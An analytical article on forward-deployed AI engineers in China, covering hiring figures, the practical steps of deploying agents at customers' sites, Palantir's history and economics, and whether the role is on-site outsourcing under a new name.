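In December 2025 Caixin Global reported that applicants for AI jobs on Maimai outnumbered vacancies for the first time. Applications had risen by 672% in the first ten months of the year, faster than job advertisements had. etnet reported 1.23 candidates per AI vacancy in the first four months of 2026, up from 1.02 a year earlier. For forward-deployed engineers, however, Liepin found only 0.28 candidates per vacancy, or about three and a half vacancies per candidate.

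Both findings can be true because the first is an average over very different jobs. If 100 AI vacancies had 123 candidates, and ten of those vacancies were for forward-deployed engineers and had only three candidates, the other 90 would have 120 candidates, or 1.33 each. Candidates are even scarcer in high-performance computing, where Maimai found one qualified candidate for every seven vacancies in February 2026, ECNS reports.

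Lin Ze, the engineer who joined a cloud provider in late 2025, applied for both ordinary development posts and a forward-deployed post in the same job search. Interviewers for the development posts, which were at large technology companies, concentrated on algorithm exercises and the theory behind them, and Lin repeatedly failed in the final round. For the forward-deployed post, Lin's experience of connecting systems and fixing faults on customers' premises mattered most, and the offer came within a week.

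The figure of 0.28 probably exaggerates the shortage of people who could do the work. If Liepin counts only people who already have the title or have asked for such a job, it will find few, because the title is so new in China. A programmer like Lin, who had the right experience under another job title, might not have been counted until after changing jobs. The harder task is finding people who can both program and deal with customers, and neither Maimai nor Liepin has published a count of them.

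## What does such an engineer do at a customer's site?

A forward-deployed engineer's project in Singapore lasts six weeks to six months, according to AsiaOne. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, usually sends a team of five to seven people for 45 days at a time, AWS manager Taimur Rashid says in 电脑商情在线's *最近流行的前向部署工程师到底是怎样一种存在？* (2026).

Engineers do some of this work away from the customer's site. *一天一万元疯抢FDE，藏着AI落地的残酷真相* (孙, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine both invited Zhang Jian to interview in August. The ByteDance job was mainly to improve the company's own agent, with occasional trips, and Alibaba Cloud allowed remote work. But some startups wanted engineers to travel for long periods.

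### Choosing the task

Customers often don't know what to ask for. In March 2026 a Harvard student called Lawted visited the boss of a logistics company in Shenzhen to "install lobster", the Chinese nickname for the agent software OpenClaw. 虎嗅's *FDE在中国* (2026) reports that the boss had never used Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, but had looked up why Nvidia's share price had soared and concluded from short videos that AI meant OpenClaw. Lawted installed Doubao instead. The boss had it tell a fortune, then invited Lawted to bring AI into the company. Other customers have asked for a replacement for Siemens's simulation software, or for a machine that finds new clients automatically.

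Song Minpeng, an engineer working mainly in Guangdong, asks customers which step is the most tedious but has to be done every day. At a property company, Song went out with the site survey staff and saw them record shop details, telephone numbers and coordinates by hand. Song then built a tool that fills in the record from a photograph, according to *这个“一眼看不懂工作内容”的新职业，能“火”多久* (陈, 2026).

A badly chosen task may go unnoticed until the staff refuse to use the result. 聯合新聞網's *善用前線工程師 加速 AI 應用* (2026) describes a manufacturer whose central IT department spent half a year on a search tool for repair records. The department wanted the workshops to put ten years of records in order first, and the project failed because of the extra work. Engineers then watched the technicians for a week. The technicians needed a way to match a strange noise and an error code with old handwritten notes, and a first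 version took three weeks. The article says this tool made repairs over 40% more efficient, but the figure is weak evidence because the article doesn't name the manufacturer or explain the measurement.

Some customers' problems are best solved without AI. 虎嗅 found factories with modern production lines whose managers still relied on Excel, WeChat messages and totals added by hand. Engineers there had to install office software and sort out parts lists before an agent could do anything useful, and many requests needed only ordinary programming.

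Agrawal writes in *What does a Forward Deployed Engineer do?* that before building anything, the engineer and the customer also agree on what success means and how to measure it. For example, an insurer might want clerks to spend half as long on each claim without making more mistakes. Liu Haifeng, who runs a Beijing software company, warns in 千龙网's *新商学观察｜企业如何发挥FDE在推进AI项目落地中的关键作用？* (2026) that if the two sides don't agree on what "finished" means, they end up redoing the work and arguing over it.

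### Getting the data

The engineer next needs access to the records the task depends on. At a meeting of forward-deployed engineers in Beijing in August, Chen found that many were stuck because customers, worried about data security, would show them only part of what they needed. Liu Haifeng also blames rivalry between departments, since a department that controls the data may not want to share it.

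Li Feng, a consultant at the Chinese software company Kingdee, wants the terms written down early. They should state which departments will open their data, whose checking work will become simpler, and who will sign for the final result. Naming the people whose work will become simpler is delicate because they may fear for their jobs, and they are often the ones who know how the data is organised.

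Employees can use agents that lack access to company data, but they have to do much of the work themselves. Feng Luyao, who used to sell to businesses for a large technology company, told 孙 about customers where several hundred employees used an office product and had built many agents in it. The customers' data was stored elsewhere, so employees typed it in and checked every decision by hand.

Customers who want the engineers may still be unprepared for them. 电脑商情在线 quotes Rashid as saying that customers are excited to get the engineers, then realise they haven't arranged secure access or settled their own procedures. Commonwealth Bank of Australia worried that daily work would distract its staff, so it proposed that both teams spend three uninterrupted weeks in Seattle.

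### Choosing a model and where it runs

In one job advertisement for its overseas business BytePlus, ByteDance asks engineers to compare several models on the same task and to reduce delay and cost. The most accurate model isn't always the best choice. An insurer, for example, can use a cheap model to sort letters by subject and keep an expensive one for disputed claims. A poor choice leads to a large bill or a long wait once the number of users grows. Engineers can reduce both by storing answers and reusing them for similar questions.

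The engineer also has to decide whose computers the model will run on. Renting a model over the internet is simplest, but some customers won't let their records leave the building. Lenovo (2026) advertised in Wuhan for engineers to install AI on private clouds, which are computing systems reserved for a single customer. Their duties include planning how much computing power the customer needs. Models that their makers offer only over the internet can't be installed on a private cloud.

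An engineer employed by a model's seller isn't a neutral adviser. Andrew Ng, the founder of the online education company Coursera, argues in Caixin Global that such engineers exist to build their employer's products deep into the customer's business, which limits the customer's later choices. He would rather see companies train their own staff. The ByteDance advertisement partly supports his argument, since the stated purpose of comparing the models is to help bring ByteDance's products to market.

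### Documents and tools

A language model hasn't been trained on the insurer's policies, so engineers usually use retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the company's documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then answers from those passages.

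The method fails if the search returns last year's policy or half of a table. The answer may still read well, so the error shows only when somebody checks it against the right document. The search also can't find unwritten rules. 聯合新聞網 describes a financial institution where the model kept making mistakes about regulations. Engineers who sat with the compliance staff discovered that the staff followed unwritten in-house habits when citing the law.

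Besides reading through retrieval, the agent can act by using tools, which are small programs that each perform one action. The engineer decides which tools the agent gets, what information each requires, and what happens if some of it is missing. If the tools are badly described, the agent may pick the wrong one or enter the accident date where the claim date should go.

Engineers can assemble these parts on a platform such as Tencent Cloud's. 华尔街见闻's *企业AI最后一公里* (2026) reports that Tencent created its certificate in forward-deployed engineering by renaming the platform's certificate for AI application engineers. Tencent evidently sees building agents on its platform as a large part of the job.

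### Testing on old cases

The engineer collects past cases whose correct outcomes the customer knows and tests the agent on them. Scale AI's *Frontier Agents Engineer (Forward Deployed Engineering)*, an American advertisement for a similar job, calls for such collections of known answers and for tests that detect when a change has made the system worse. Agrawal writes that engineers repeat the tests after every change. An instruction that fixes the agent's handling of burst pipes could easily worsen its handling of storm damage.

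Some outputs have no single correct version. For example, two good summaries of a borrower's credit risk may have almost no sentences in common. In such cases, ByteDance and Scale AI both ask engineers to use a second language model as a judge. The judge is cheap and fast, but it can make the same mistakes as the model it is judging, so ByteDance also wants people to help evaluate the outputs.

The easiest mistake is to test only on tidy cases. If the insurer supplies only claims with complete paperwork, the agent will score well in testing and then do badly on real claims with blurred photographs. Old cases can also contain staff errors, and an engineer who doesn't check why the agent's answers differ from the staff's decisions may train the agent to repeat those errors.

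### Permissions and human approval

The engineer has to decide what the agent may do alone and what needs a clerk's approval, as the insurer's payments do. Liu Yuxuan, an investor at the Chinese firm CDH, told 孙 that businesses would refuse an AI with even a 0.01% chance of deleting their data or getting one entry in the accounts wrong. Testing can't reduce that chance to zero, but an agent with read-only access to the accounts can't delete them even by mistake.

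Rashid said in June that nearly all of AWS's conversations with customers about agents in the previous two months were about how to control the agents, and none were about what agents could do. AsiaOne reports that Yap Wei Yih, a forward-deployed engineer at Google, has worked on safety limits for a bank's AI financial products and customer service agents.

Leaving security rules until just before launch can stop a finished project. Ji Hailiang, the co-founder of a Chinese data company, told 千龙网 that this is one of five common reasons for failure. The others are poor data, shifting goals, staff knowledge that never gets into the system, and no estimate of the financial return. Requiring too many approvals can also let errors through, because a clerk who has to approve 400 correct payments a day will soon stop reading them and will probably approve an incorrect one too.

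### From trial to daily use

So far the agent could have run on copies of the customer's data, but to do real work it has to connect to the software the customer already uses. ByteDance's general advertisement for a forward-deployed engineer asks for someone who can make these connections within the customer's security rules. Old programs may offer no convenient way to connect, and connections can break halfway through a task, leaving missing or duplicate records. For example, if the payment system doesn't respond and the agent tries again, it might pay the claimant twice. Scale AI asks its engineers to plan for repeated attempts and for a fallback when part of the system fails.

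The pilot on real cases comes next, usually with staff checking everything. It can take much longer than building the first version. OpenAI's engineers produced a demonstration for a semiconductor company in four weeks, then spent four months labeling every result with its data source, Liu Yuxuan told Sun. Liu considers the labels more of a psychological need than a practical one. That seems too dismissive, because an employee who can see where a number came from can check it in seconds instead of searching for the source.

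Chinese advertisements differ over how much of this later work the engineer does. The BytePlus vacancy for combined forward-deployed and pre-sales work stopped at a prototype, but ByteDance's general advertisement includes turning prototypes into systems for daily use. Lenovo asks for production-ready systems and explicitly rules out mere demonstrations. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advertisement for a post in Tokyo, says the engineer's success will depend on whether customers use the system in production and whether it changes their work.

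After the launch, the engineer watches for signs of trouble, such as more cases going to clerks or a sudden rise in cost. A working agent may fail after a supplier changes the layout of its invoices or the model's maker releases a new version. In its advertisement, ByteDance asks for ways to observe what the agent is doing and makes the engineer responsible for the agent's long-term stability and for getting people to use it.

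Finally, the customer's staff need to manage without the engineer. 聯合新聞網 recommends training a few of them to maintain the agent's instructions. Liu Haifeng has seen projects that depended on one person and stopped when that person left. But in China many engineers don't get as far as a handover. Guo Qizhi, another investor at CDH, told 孙 that many forward-deployed engineers currently just train the customer's staff, by teaching AI courses and running AI competitions.

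### A logistics firm in Shenzhen

The Chinese press has described how one such project started, also at a Shenzhen logistics firm, possibly the one Lawted visited. Of the firm's 40 to 50 employees, 20 to 30 were retyping details from PDF files into spreadsheets. In a demonstration, AI did in seconds what took an employee minutes, and a preliminary agreement followed.

The task was well chosen because it is repetitive, it occupies about half the company's staff, and anyone can check the result against the original document. But a demonstration tests only the reading and copying. It doesn't show how often the software misreads badly scanned pages, how long employees would spend checking its work, or whether it can enter records in the firm's own system. Nobody has reported what the firm saved or whether the software went into daily use.

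### An invented example

Suppose a larger logistics company receives 2,500 documents a day and an employee needs three minutes to type in each one. Typing them all in takes 125 staff hours a day. The company then installs an agent that enters most documents by itself and passes the 10% with the lowest confidence scores to an employee. Those 250 documents still take three minutes each, or 12.5 hours in total, so the company saves 112.5 staff hours a day.

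The other 2,250 documents go straight into the system. If 0.5% of them contain an unnoticed mistake, about 11 bad records enter the system every day, or some 2,800 in a year of 250 working days. A mistake might be as minor as a misspelt street, or it might send a container to the wrong port. The employees made mistakes too, so a careful engineer would measure their error rate before blaming the agent.

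The company could ask people to check more documents. The table compares the original rule with two ways of doubling the number checked, assuming people catch every mistake in the documents they check.

| Documents that people check | Staff hours a day | Bad records a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, those the agent is least sure about | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| 20%, with the extra 10% picked at random | 25 | 10 |
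| 20%, with the extra 10% containing half of the remaining mistakes | 25 | 5.6 |

If the extra documents are picked at random, preventing 1.25 bad records a day takes 12.5 hours, or ten hours each. If the engineer can find a rule that identifies the risky documents, such as those with handwriting or from new suppliers, preventing one takes only about 2.2 hours. That is worth spending to avoid losing a container, but too long for a misspelt street. The engineer therefore has to learn both which mistakes the agent makes and which ones matter to the company.

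Small tests can't reliably measure errors this rare. With an error rate of 0.5%, a demonstration on ten documents has a 95% chance of showing no mistakes, and a test on 200 documents still has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, the engineer would need about 600 documents in a row without a mistake, each checked against an answer that somebody has verified. The engineer has to repeat the test after any significant change to the agent. Building an agent that reads documents might take a few days, but the testing and the review rules could easily take weeks.

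### Engineering or communication?

People in the business disagree about which skill matters most. Rashid chooses software engineering, especially using AI to write software and connect systems. 电脑商情在线 quotes the example of a customer who can use a model to find security holes in its code, but repairing them means changing, testing and deploying the code, which takes experience. Scale AI asks for at least four years of software engineering. Zhang Jian found that the Chinese cloud companies expected applicants to know everything from servers to agent platforms.

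Ram and Wu Mingze, the two engineers Caixin Global interviewed, put communication first. Wei Lei, who founded a Chinese community of more than 8,000 people interested in the job, said the hardest part is winning over the customer. Chen Han, an engineer in Jiangsu, had years of development experience but discovered a weakness in communication. Chen advises showing customers where a particular problem lies, how to fix it and what the return would be, rather than lecturing them about their own industry.

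Guo Qizhi goes further and thinks the best candidate is a former star salesperson, because AI can now write the code. Sharan Thangavel, an engineer at OpenAI, recommends empathy and relationship-building as a foundation for the work. Lu Xinglong, who founded a research community for the profession, expects experts in a particular industry to have an advantage over technical experts. Some employers seem to agree. Chen Han has seen a carmaker ask for experience building whole vehicles, and an energy company ask for five to ten years in energy.

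Much of this disagreement comes from the different customers these people serve. Wu is self-employed and has no work without persuading a small company to pay for it. Rashid's teams go to customers who have already approached AWS and often have large, complicated systems. Guo's argument is the least convincing, because AI has made the demonstration easier to build than the rest of the project. A salesperson with an AI coding tool could probably produce something like the Shenzhen demonstration, but might not know to test whether a repeated payment request pays a claimant twice.

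Palantir says only about 20% of an algorithm team meets its requirement to understand both the business and the algorithms. Kenny Mendes of the American software company Superhuman similarly looks for people who think like consultants and can write production-ready code, according to IT Brew's *What it’s like to work in tech’s hottest new role*.

ByteDance's advertisements suggest that client skills matter more in senior roles. The minimum requirements for an ordinary forward-deployed engineer are entirely technical: a relevant degree or equivalent experience, more than three years of software development, and practice in building AI applications. For the leader of a team of such engineers, ByteDance requires five years of technical work with clients and the ability to handle client communication alone, and it prefers people who have dealt with top executives. Lenovo wants both technical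 and client skills even from applicants with only two years' experience. Its engineers must explain complex technology to people without a technical background and make decisions on their own at the customer's site.

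## Why do AI companies send engineers to customers?

A software company normally writes a program once and sells it many times, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. The company gives up that advantage when an engineer spends three months at one insurer, because it can't sell those months to anybody else. Palantir accepted this cost for years, and the AI companies that now hire forward-deployed engineers are mostly following its example.

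### How Palantir worked

Palantir began in 2003 with software for American counter-terrorism agencies. According to *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026), in 2011 it took its solutions engineers and integration engineers, who typically had low status in engineering departments, and renamed them forward-deployed engineers. Palantir had more of them than ordinary software engineers until 2016, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry.

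In *Reflections on Palantir*, Nabeel Qureshi describes how the company divided work between two groups of engineers. He worked there for eight years from 2015 and still owned Palantir shares when he wrote it. The forward-deployed engineers spent three or four days a week at the customer's offices, often in teams of four or five. They wrote code quickly and took shortcuts. The product engineers stayed at Palantir, rarely met customers, and rewrote the useful parts of that code so that other customers could use them too.

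Qureshi's first big customer was Airbus, which wanted to build its A350 airliner faster. He moved to Toulouse for a year and worked in the factory four days a week. The team put information on work orders, missing parts and quality problems in one program, where staff could also look up how colleagues had dealt with similar faults. Qureshi says this helped Airbus quadruple the pace of production, though Airbus was trying to speed up anyway and he isn't the best judge of his own project. The team's only task was to solve Airbus's problem, and product engineers were responsible for working out whether anyone else could use the result.

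Palantir's main commercial product, Foundry, grew out of such projects. Engineers at customers' sites kept doing the same dull jobs by hand, so product engineers wrote a tool for each. One tool brought in data from other companies' software, another drew charts, and a third built simple applications. Foundry provided more than half of Palantir's revenue by the time Qureshi wrote. Palantir's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 80% in 2023, compared with 32% at Accenture, a consulting company that mainly sells people's time.

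*How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Kepler* (Ganesh, 2026) describes a storage system for financial transactions that Palantir designed around 2013 without getting to know the customers whose records it would hold. The system filed records in ten-minute blocks to make old ones easy to delete. At a large financial institution, it treated a blank date as 1 January 1970 and tried to create a block for every ten minutes since then, about 2.3 million in all. Vinoo Ganesh, who worked on such systems at Palantir, recalls that it needed 14 terabytes of memory just to start. An engineer who had spent a week with the institution's records would probably have known that some dates were missing.

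Field work can also produce code that helps a customer but harms the supplier. Ganesh once wrote a short script to delete a customer's old data as a temporary fix. A year later the script had spread through an organisation of almost 100,000 people, and Palantir had to support it for years. Ganesh now judges forward-deployed engineers by what they add to the product, because work that satisfies a customer may bring the company only extra maintenance.

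### Years of losses

Palantir often paid for the early work itself. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2020), the prospectus for its stock market listing, explains that it ran pilots at little or no charge and expected to earn the money back later. Palantir divided its customers at the end of 2019 into three groups and showed what happened to them over the next six months. The contribution in the table is revenue minus the costs of selling, installing and running the software. It does not subtract research, administration or pay in shares. Some figures are calculated from Palantir's rounded percentages.

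| Customers at the end of 2019 | Revenue, 2019 ($m) | Contribution, 2019 ($m) | Revenue, first half of 2020 ($m) | Contribution, first half of 2020 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and others paying under $100,000 | 0.6 | −65.4 | 18.8 | −13.9 |
| Larger accounts that made a loss | 176.3 | −76 | 160.5 | +56 |
| Larger accounts that made a profit | 565.7 | +311 | 296.3 | +201 |

Palantir sorted the larger accounts by whether they made a profit, so the 2019 gap between the two groups proves nothing. Their results over the next six months are better evidence. The loss-making accounts brought in almost as much as in all of 2019 and became profitable. A group picked for its losses will usually do somewhat better the next year by chance alone, but the profitable accounts' margin also rose, from 55% to 68%.

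Palantir attributed its better results to higher revenue and to needing far fewer engineers and much less time to install its software. In the second quarter of 2020, a new customer could start work after 14 days on average, less than a fifth of the time it took a year earlier. Connecting the software to companies' large accounting and inventory programs took as little as 4 days, down from as many as 45. Palantir also moved engineers back and forth between customers and product development, so that the people improving the product had seen where it failed.

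All this took years and a lot of money. Palantir still lost $580 million in 2019, sixteen years after it began. Other companies want to copy it because of its success since then. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Palantir's latest quarterly revenue was $1.94 billion, up 93% from a year earlier.

### What an engineer has to bring in

Suppose a Chinese cloud company employs a forward-deployed engineer who costs 1.2 million yuan a year, enough to cover the 975,000 yuan at the top of ByteDance's advertised range plus insurance contributions and travel. If the company has a gross margin of 40% on the language models and cloud computing it sells, the engineer's customers must spend an extra 1.2 million ÷ 0.4 = 3 million yuan a year to cover that cost. If they would have spent 500,000 yuan anyway, they must spend 3.5 million yuan in total.

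If one customer takes up the engineer's whole year, that customer has to bring in the entire 3 million yuan. But the engineer may be able to reuse parts of the work, such as the connection to a common accounting program or a set of tests for reading invoices. If that lets the engineer serve four customers a year, each needs to bring in only 750,000 yuan.

| Customers served in a year | Needed from each at a 20% margin (yuan) | At a 40% margin (yuan) | At a 60% margin (yuan) |
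|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | 3,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 1,500,000 | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| 8 | 750,000 | 375,000 | 250,000 |

Even 750,000 yuan is a lot to earn from selling tokens. An insurer that handles 1,000 claims a day with an agent that uses 50,000 tokens per claim would spend 500 yuan a day, or 182,500 yuan a year, at an assumed price of 10 yuan per million tokens. The cloud company's margin on that would be 73,000 yuan, enough to pay for about three weeks of the engineer's time.

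A single agent of this kind therefore doesn't justify sending an engineer for long. It becomes worthwhile if the insurer later uses AI in many departments, moves its databases to the same cloud, or pays a fee for the engineer. A fee of 600,000 yuan would halve the 3 million yuan the engineer has to bring in.

The calculation is also sensitive to price. The cloud company has direct costs of 1.8 million yuan on revenue of 3 million, which leaves 1.2 million to pay the engineer. If a competitor forces it to cut prices by 20% and customers use no more than before, revenue drops to 2.4 million and that margin halves to 600,000. Reusing the engineer's work for more customers is one of the few ways to make up the difference without raising prices.

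Palantir's former chief financial officer, quoted by the venture capital firm Compound, advises that contracts of $20,000 to $100,000 can't support forward-deployed engineers unless the company plans to turn the work into a product, but contracts of $1 million or more can. The example fits this advice fairly well, since its 750,000 yuan is about $112,000, just above the lower range. Chinese engineers cost less than American ones, so Chinese companies can probably accept somewhat smaller contracts. But they can't afford to copy the Airbus project for ordinary customers. Palantir's twenty largest customers paid it an average of $24.8 million each in 2019.

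### What the Chinese companies want to sell

Alibaba has published the most about its reasons. In March 2026, it described its language model service as a new engine of growth for its cloud (Alibaba, 2026). It also set up a business group, Alibaba Token Hub, to "create, deliver, and apply tokens", according to Alibaba Cloud. The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth* reports that customers' use of tokens on Alibaba's model platform had risen sixfold in three months. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that success with agents depends on closely integrating the model with the application. Forward-deployed engineers do this integration, though Wu wasn't talking about them in particular.

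Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue has since grown. Its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports AI cloud and computing revenue of 48.4 billion yuan, up 45% from a year earlier, with about a quarter coming from AI products. The business's revenue reached 61 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings* reports that revenue from AI products was 17.9 billion yuan, up 45% from the previous quarter.

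Some of that money comes from AI labs, which rent computing power to develop their own models and have little need for outside engineers. But Alibaba said that demand was spreading to carmakers, financial companies and biotechnology firms. These customers have older systems and fewer AI specialists, so the more Alibaba depends on them for growth, the more useful forward-deployed engineers should be.

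Alibaba has also spent heavily in advance. It invested 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter, mostly in AI infrastructure, partly because it expected customers to adopt agents, and another 50.5 billion in the September quarter. In both quarters it spent more cash than it took in. An idle computer costs as much as a busy one but earns nothing. If the engineer in the invented example filled idle machines, nearly all of the customers' spending would be gain, and the amount needed would fall from 3 million yuan towards 1.2 million. Alibaba describes demand as strong, so few of its machines are probably idle now, but this would become important if demand slowed.

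AI companies have new agent products for their engineers to install at customers' offices. Alibaba, for example, launched QwenWork, an agent for office work that connects to Alibaba Cloud and to DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging app. In the June quarter, the division that includes QwenWork, the Qwen consumer app and the model labs made an adjusted loss of 13.9 billion yuan, while the cloud and computing division made a profit of 5.6 billion yuan. So for now Alibaba earns its AI profits from computing, and an engineer who gets a customer to use an agent every day helps sell that computing, even if the agent itself loses money.

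None of these figures shows how much business Alibaba's forward-deployed engineers bring in. ByteDance is private and doesn't publish comparable accounts. The closest ByteDance comes to stating its motives is in its BytePlus advertisement, which gives the aim of bringing its own products to market. Tencent's certificate for partners' engineers presumably serves the same aim, since it teaches them to build systems that run on Tencent's platform.

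### What analysts infer

Analysts also say AI companies send engineers because customers find their models hard to tell apart. Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times that the leading Chinese and American models perform similarly on most tasks. Customers now ask about speed, reliability and cost, so the company that can make a model work in a real business gains the advantage. Chen was commenting on DeepSeek's September recruitment of about 150 people, all for engineering posts. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, sees hiring at other leading Chinese AI companies moving the same way.

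Chen's claim is more convincing for routine office work than for the hardest tasks. Several models can copy an address from an invoice, and a logistics company gains little from one that is also better at mathematics. Most Chinese businesses choose among Chinese models because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China.

When products are similar, sellers tend to compete on price. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model by 97%, within a week of ByteDance launching its own models at very low prices. Chen says that Chinese companies still charge a fraction of the price of expensive foreign models, and that fewer of their consumers pay. Jia Anya of the Chinese AI company SenseTime told Caixin Global that the American AI giants have realised there is more profit in serving businesses than consumers. If so, the difference is probably greater in China, where consumers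 pay less.

Installation also makes it harder for a customer to leave. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max (the numbers that make up the model), so a customer with enough computers can run it without Alibaba Cloud. The connections, permissions and tests that an engineer has built around the model are harder to move. Ganesh saw something similar at Palantir, where customers came to describe their own work in the product's vocabulary. Andrew Ng warns customers about the same problem. The Chinese companies haven't given this as a reason for hiring forward-deployed engineers, but they would be unlikely to tell customers if it were one.

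### American companies are doing the same

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up separate companies for this work, partly with money from other investors. In May 2026 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and which started with more than $4 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Nineteen investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators are partners in it. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, to get about 150 engineers and deployment specialists at once. A second purchase, of the applied AI firm Northslope, brings the total to hundreds of forward-deployed engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

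Anthropic's new venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs is for mid-sized companies. *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, which don't have the staff to install advanced AI by themselves. Anthropic's engineers will work alongside the venture's own. For the largest companies, Anthropic leaves most of this work to partners such as Accenture and Deloitte.

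The investors can bring customers as well as money. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. An investment firm that owns forty companies can introduce the engineers to all of them, and if several have similar accounting systems, the engineers can reuse their work. In the invented example, reuse raises the number of customers from one a year to four. The Chinese companies have kept the work inside their cloud units, so they pay for the engineers themselves, except where partner companies do the installing.

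Google Cloud is a closer match for Alibaba Cloud, because it sells computing as well as models and so profits in more ways when a customer starts using an agent. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, plans to hire more forward-deployed engineers, Caixin Global reports. The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that five American companies committed $9.75 billion to this kind of work in twelve months, including $750 million from Google Cloud. That total is about a quarter of what Accenture spends on staff in a year, so the AI companies are still small in consulting, even if they are growing fast.

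### Is it on-site outsourcing under a new name?

Chinese companies have long rented out programmers to work at a customer's office under the customer's direction, a practice called on-site outsourcing (驻场外包). Forward-deployed engineers also work on site, and critics suspect that their job is just on-site outsourcing with a new title.

Outsourcing is a hard way to make money. If a firm charges 30,000 yuan a month for a programmer who costs it 25,000, it keeps 5,000 yuan, a margin of 17%. To double that profit, it has to find a second programmer and a second buyer. A software product doesn't have this limit, because the thousandth customer needs hardly any new code.

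Custom projects have burdened Chinese business software companies for similar reasons. In 虎嗅网, the commentator 席春迎 (Xi Chunying) writes that Chinese businesses and public bodies are used to buying servers, software licences and whole IT projects. In a traditional project, the customer lists the functions it wants and the supplier builds them. A supplier that wants the contract has a strong incentive to agree to the whole list, including functions no other customer will want. Large customers often also want the system on their own computers, where the supplier can't update it along with everyone else's.

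Agreeing to customize software for each customer can create more work later. If forty customers have forty different versions and the tax authorities change the format of invoices, the supplier may have to change the code forty times. At three days each, that is 120 days of work, and the customers may not expect to pay for it. Customers also commonly hold back part of the price until they have accepted the finished system, so an argument about one function can delay payment for all of them. The supplier can be busy all year and still have little to invest in a common product, so it depends just as much on custom work the next year.

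席 thinks the same could happen to AI companies that build a new system for every customer, leaving them as software outsourcers with an AI label. Citing the market research company IDC, he writes that some Chinese forward-deployed services have their own ways of choosing people, delivering projects and passing what they learn back to headquarters, while others are essentially the same as the old on-site services. He doesn't say how many belong to each group. The article was about an August government notice that encourages companies to set up teams of forward-deployed engineers, which gives suppliers another reason to use the title.

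American investors have the same worry. In *The Palantirization of everything*, Andrusko (2026), who works for the venture capital firm a16z, warns that startups that copy Palantir's practice of sending engineers to customers, but lack its common platform, will end up with thousands of separate systems that they can't maintain. He has met hundreds of AI founders, and some of their "forward-deployed engineers" are pre-sales engineers with a new title. The change of title alone doesn't prove much, because Palantir also started by giving existing staff a new title.

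### The answer to the objection

The usual reply is that AI companies can reuse what they build for the first customer. The engineer finds a problem at one customer, colleagues at headquarters turn the solution into a standard part, and the AI company sells it to many others. In 席's words, the engineer solves the problem the first time and the product copies the solution a hundred times. In *Forward Deployed Engineering 101* (2026), Kevin Bai also argues that the economics depend on shared parts and on a clear boundary between customer work and product development. Bai, who works on applied AI at Anthropic, draws on experience as the first forward-deployed engineer at the American software company Rippling.

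AI may make custom work less of a burden. According to a Lenny's Newsletter summary of an interview with Qureshi, less technical employees can now use AI to build things that once needed senior engineers, so $250,000 contracts can support a business model that used to need $5 million ones. But somebody still has to maintain the code, and Ganesh's temporary script was also quick to write. Andrusko adds that good margins wouldn't protect a company for long if it had no common product, because dozens of competitors could make customers the same offer.

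Large Chinese technology companies have a better reason than most startups to send engineers to customers, because they also sell computing. If Alibaba loses money on an engineer, it may earn it back from years of cloud use, which an outsourcing firm can't do. One-off code is therefore less risky for Alibaba, provided the customer uses the system. A small service company that installs Alibaba's models doesn't have this advantage, because it earns only the installation fee.

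A few observable differences would show which kind of work a company is doing:

| What to look at | On-site outsourcing | Forward-deployed engineering with a product behind it |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer mainly pays for | Programmers' time | Use of software, models or computing |
| Who decides what to build | The customer | The customer and the engineer together |
| A request that only one customer has | The supplier builds it | The supplier sometimes refuses |
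| Work for the tenth similar customer | About as much as for the first | Much less |
| What the supplier has afterwards | Code for one customer | Parts that it can sell again |

The evidence from the large Chinese companies is mixed. ByteDance wants its engineers to look for needs that many customers share and to improve ByteDance's own agent, as Palantir's model requires. However, Guo Qizhi found many engineers giving AI courses, which may win customers but leave no reusable code. A company may also advertise for engineers to build reusable prototypes when nobody at headquarters has time to turn them into a product.

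Time spent on each new customer would be the best single test, because a company can't reduce it just by changing job titles. Palantir published such figures when it listed its shares. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba don't appear to have, but a programmer considering one of these jobs could ask how long the work for each of the last three customers took, and how much of the code for the third came from the first two.

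## Do AI projects succeed more often with such engineers?

Xataka links the million-yuan salaries to a wider complaint that companies outside the technology industry have spent heavily on AI without a clear return. On this view, these companies struggle to fit AI into their work, and forward-deployed engineers solve the problem. There is decent evidence that many business AI projects stall and some evidence that poor integration is a large part of the reason, but hardly any evidence that outside engineers change the outcome.

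### How many Chinese companies use AI?

In December 2026 an official of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) said that more than 30% of manufacturers "above designated size" use AI, according to CCTV News' *6600家、超1.2万亿元！我国人工智能产业规模迈上新台阶* (2026). The threshold is annual revenue of only 20 million yuan (about $3 million), so the group includes many medium-sized factories, although the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa described its members as large industrial enterprises. MIIT had already given the same figure in July, according to Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026), so the December figure isn't evidence of growth over the autumn.

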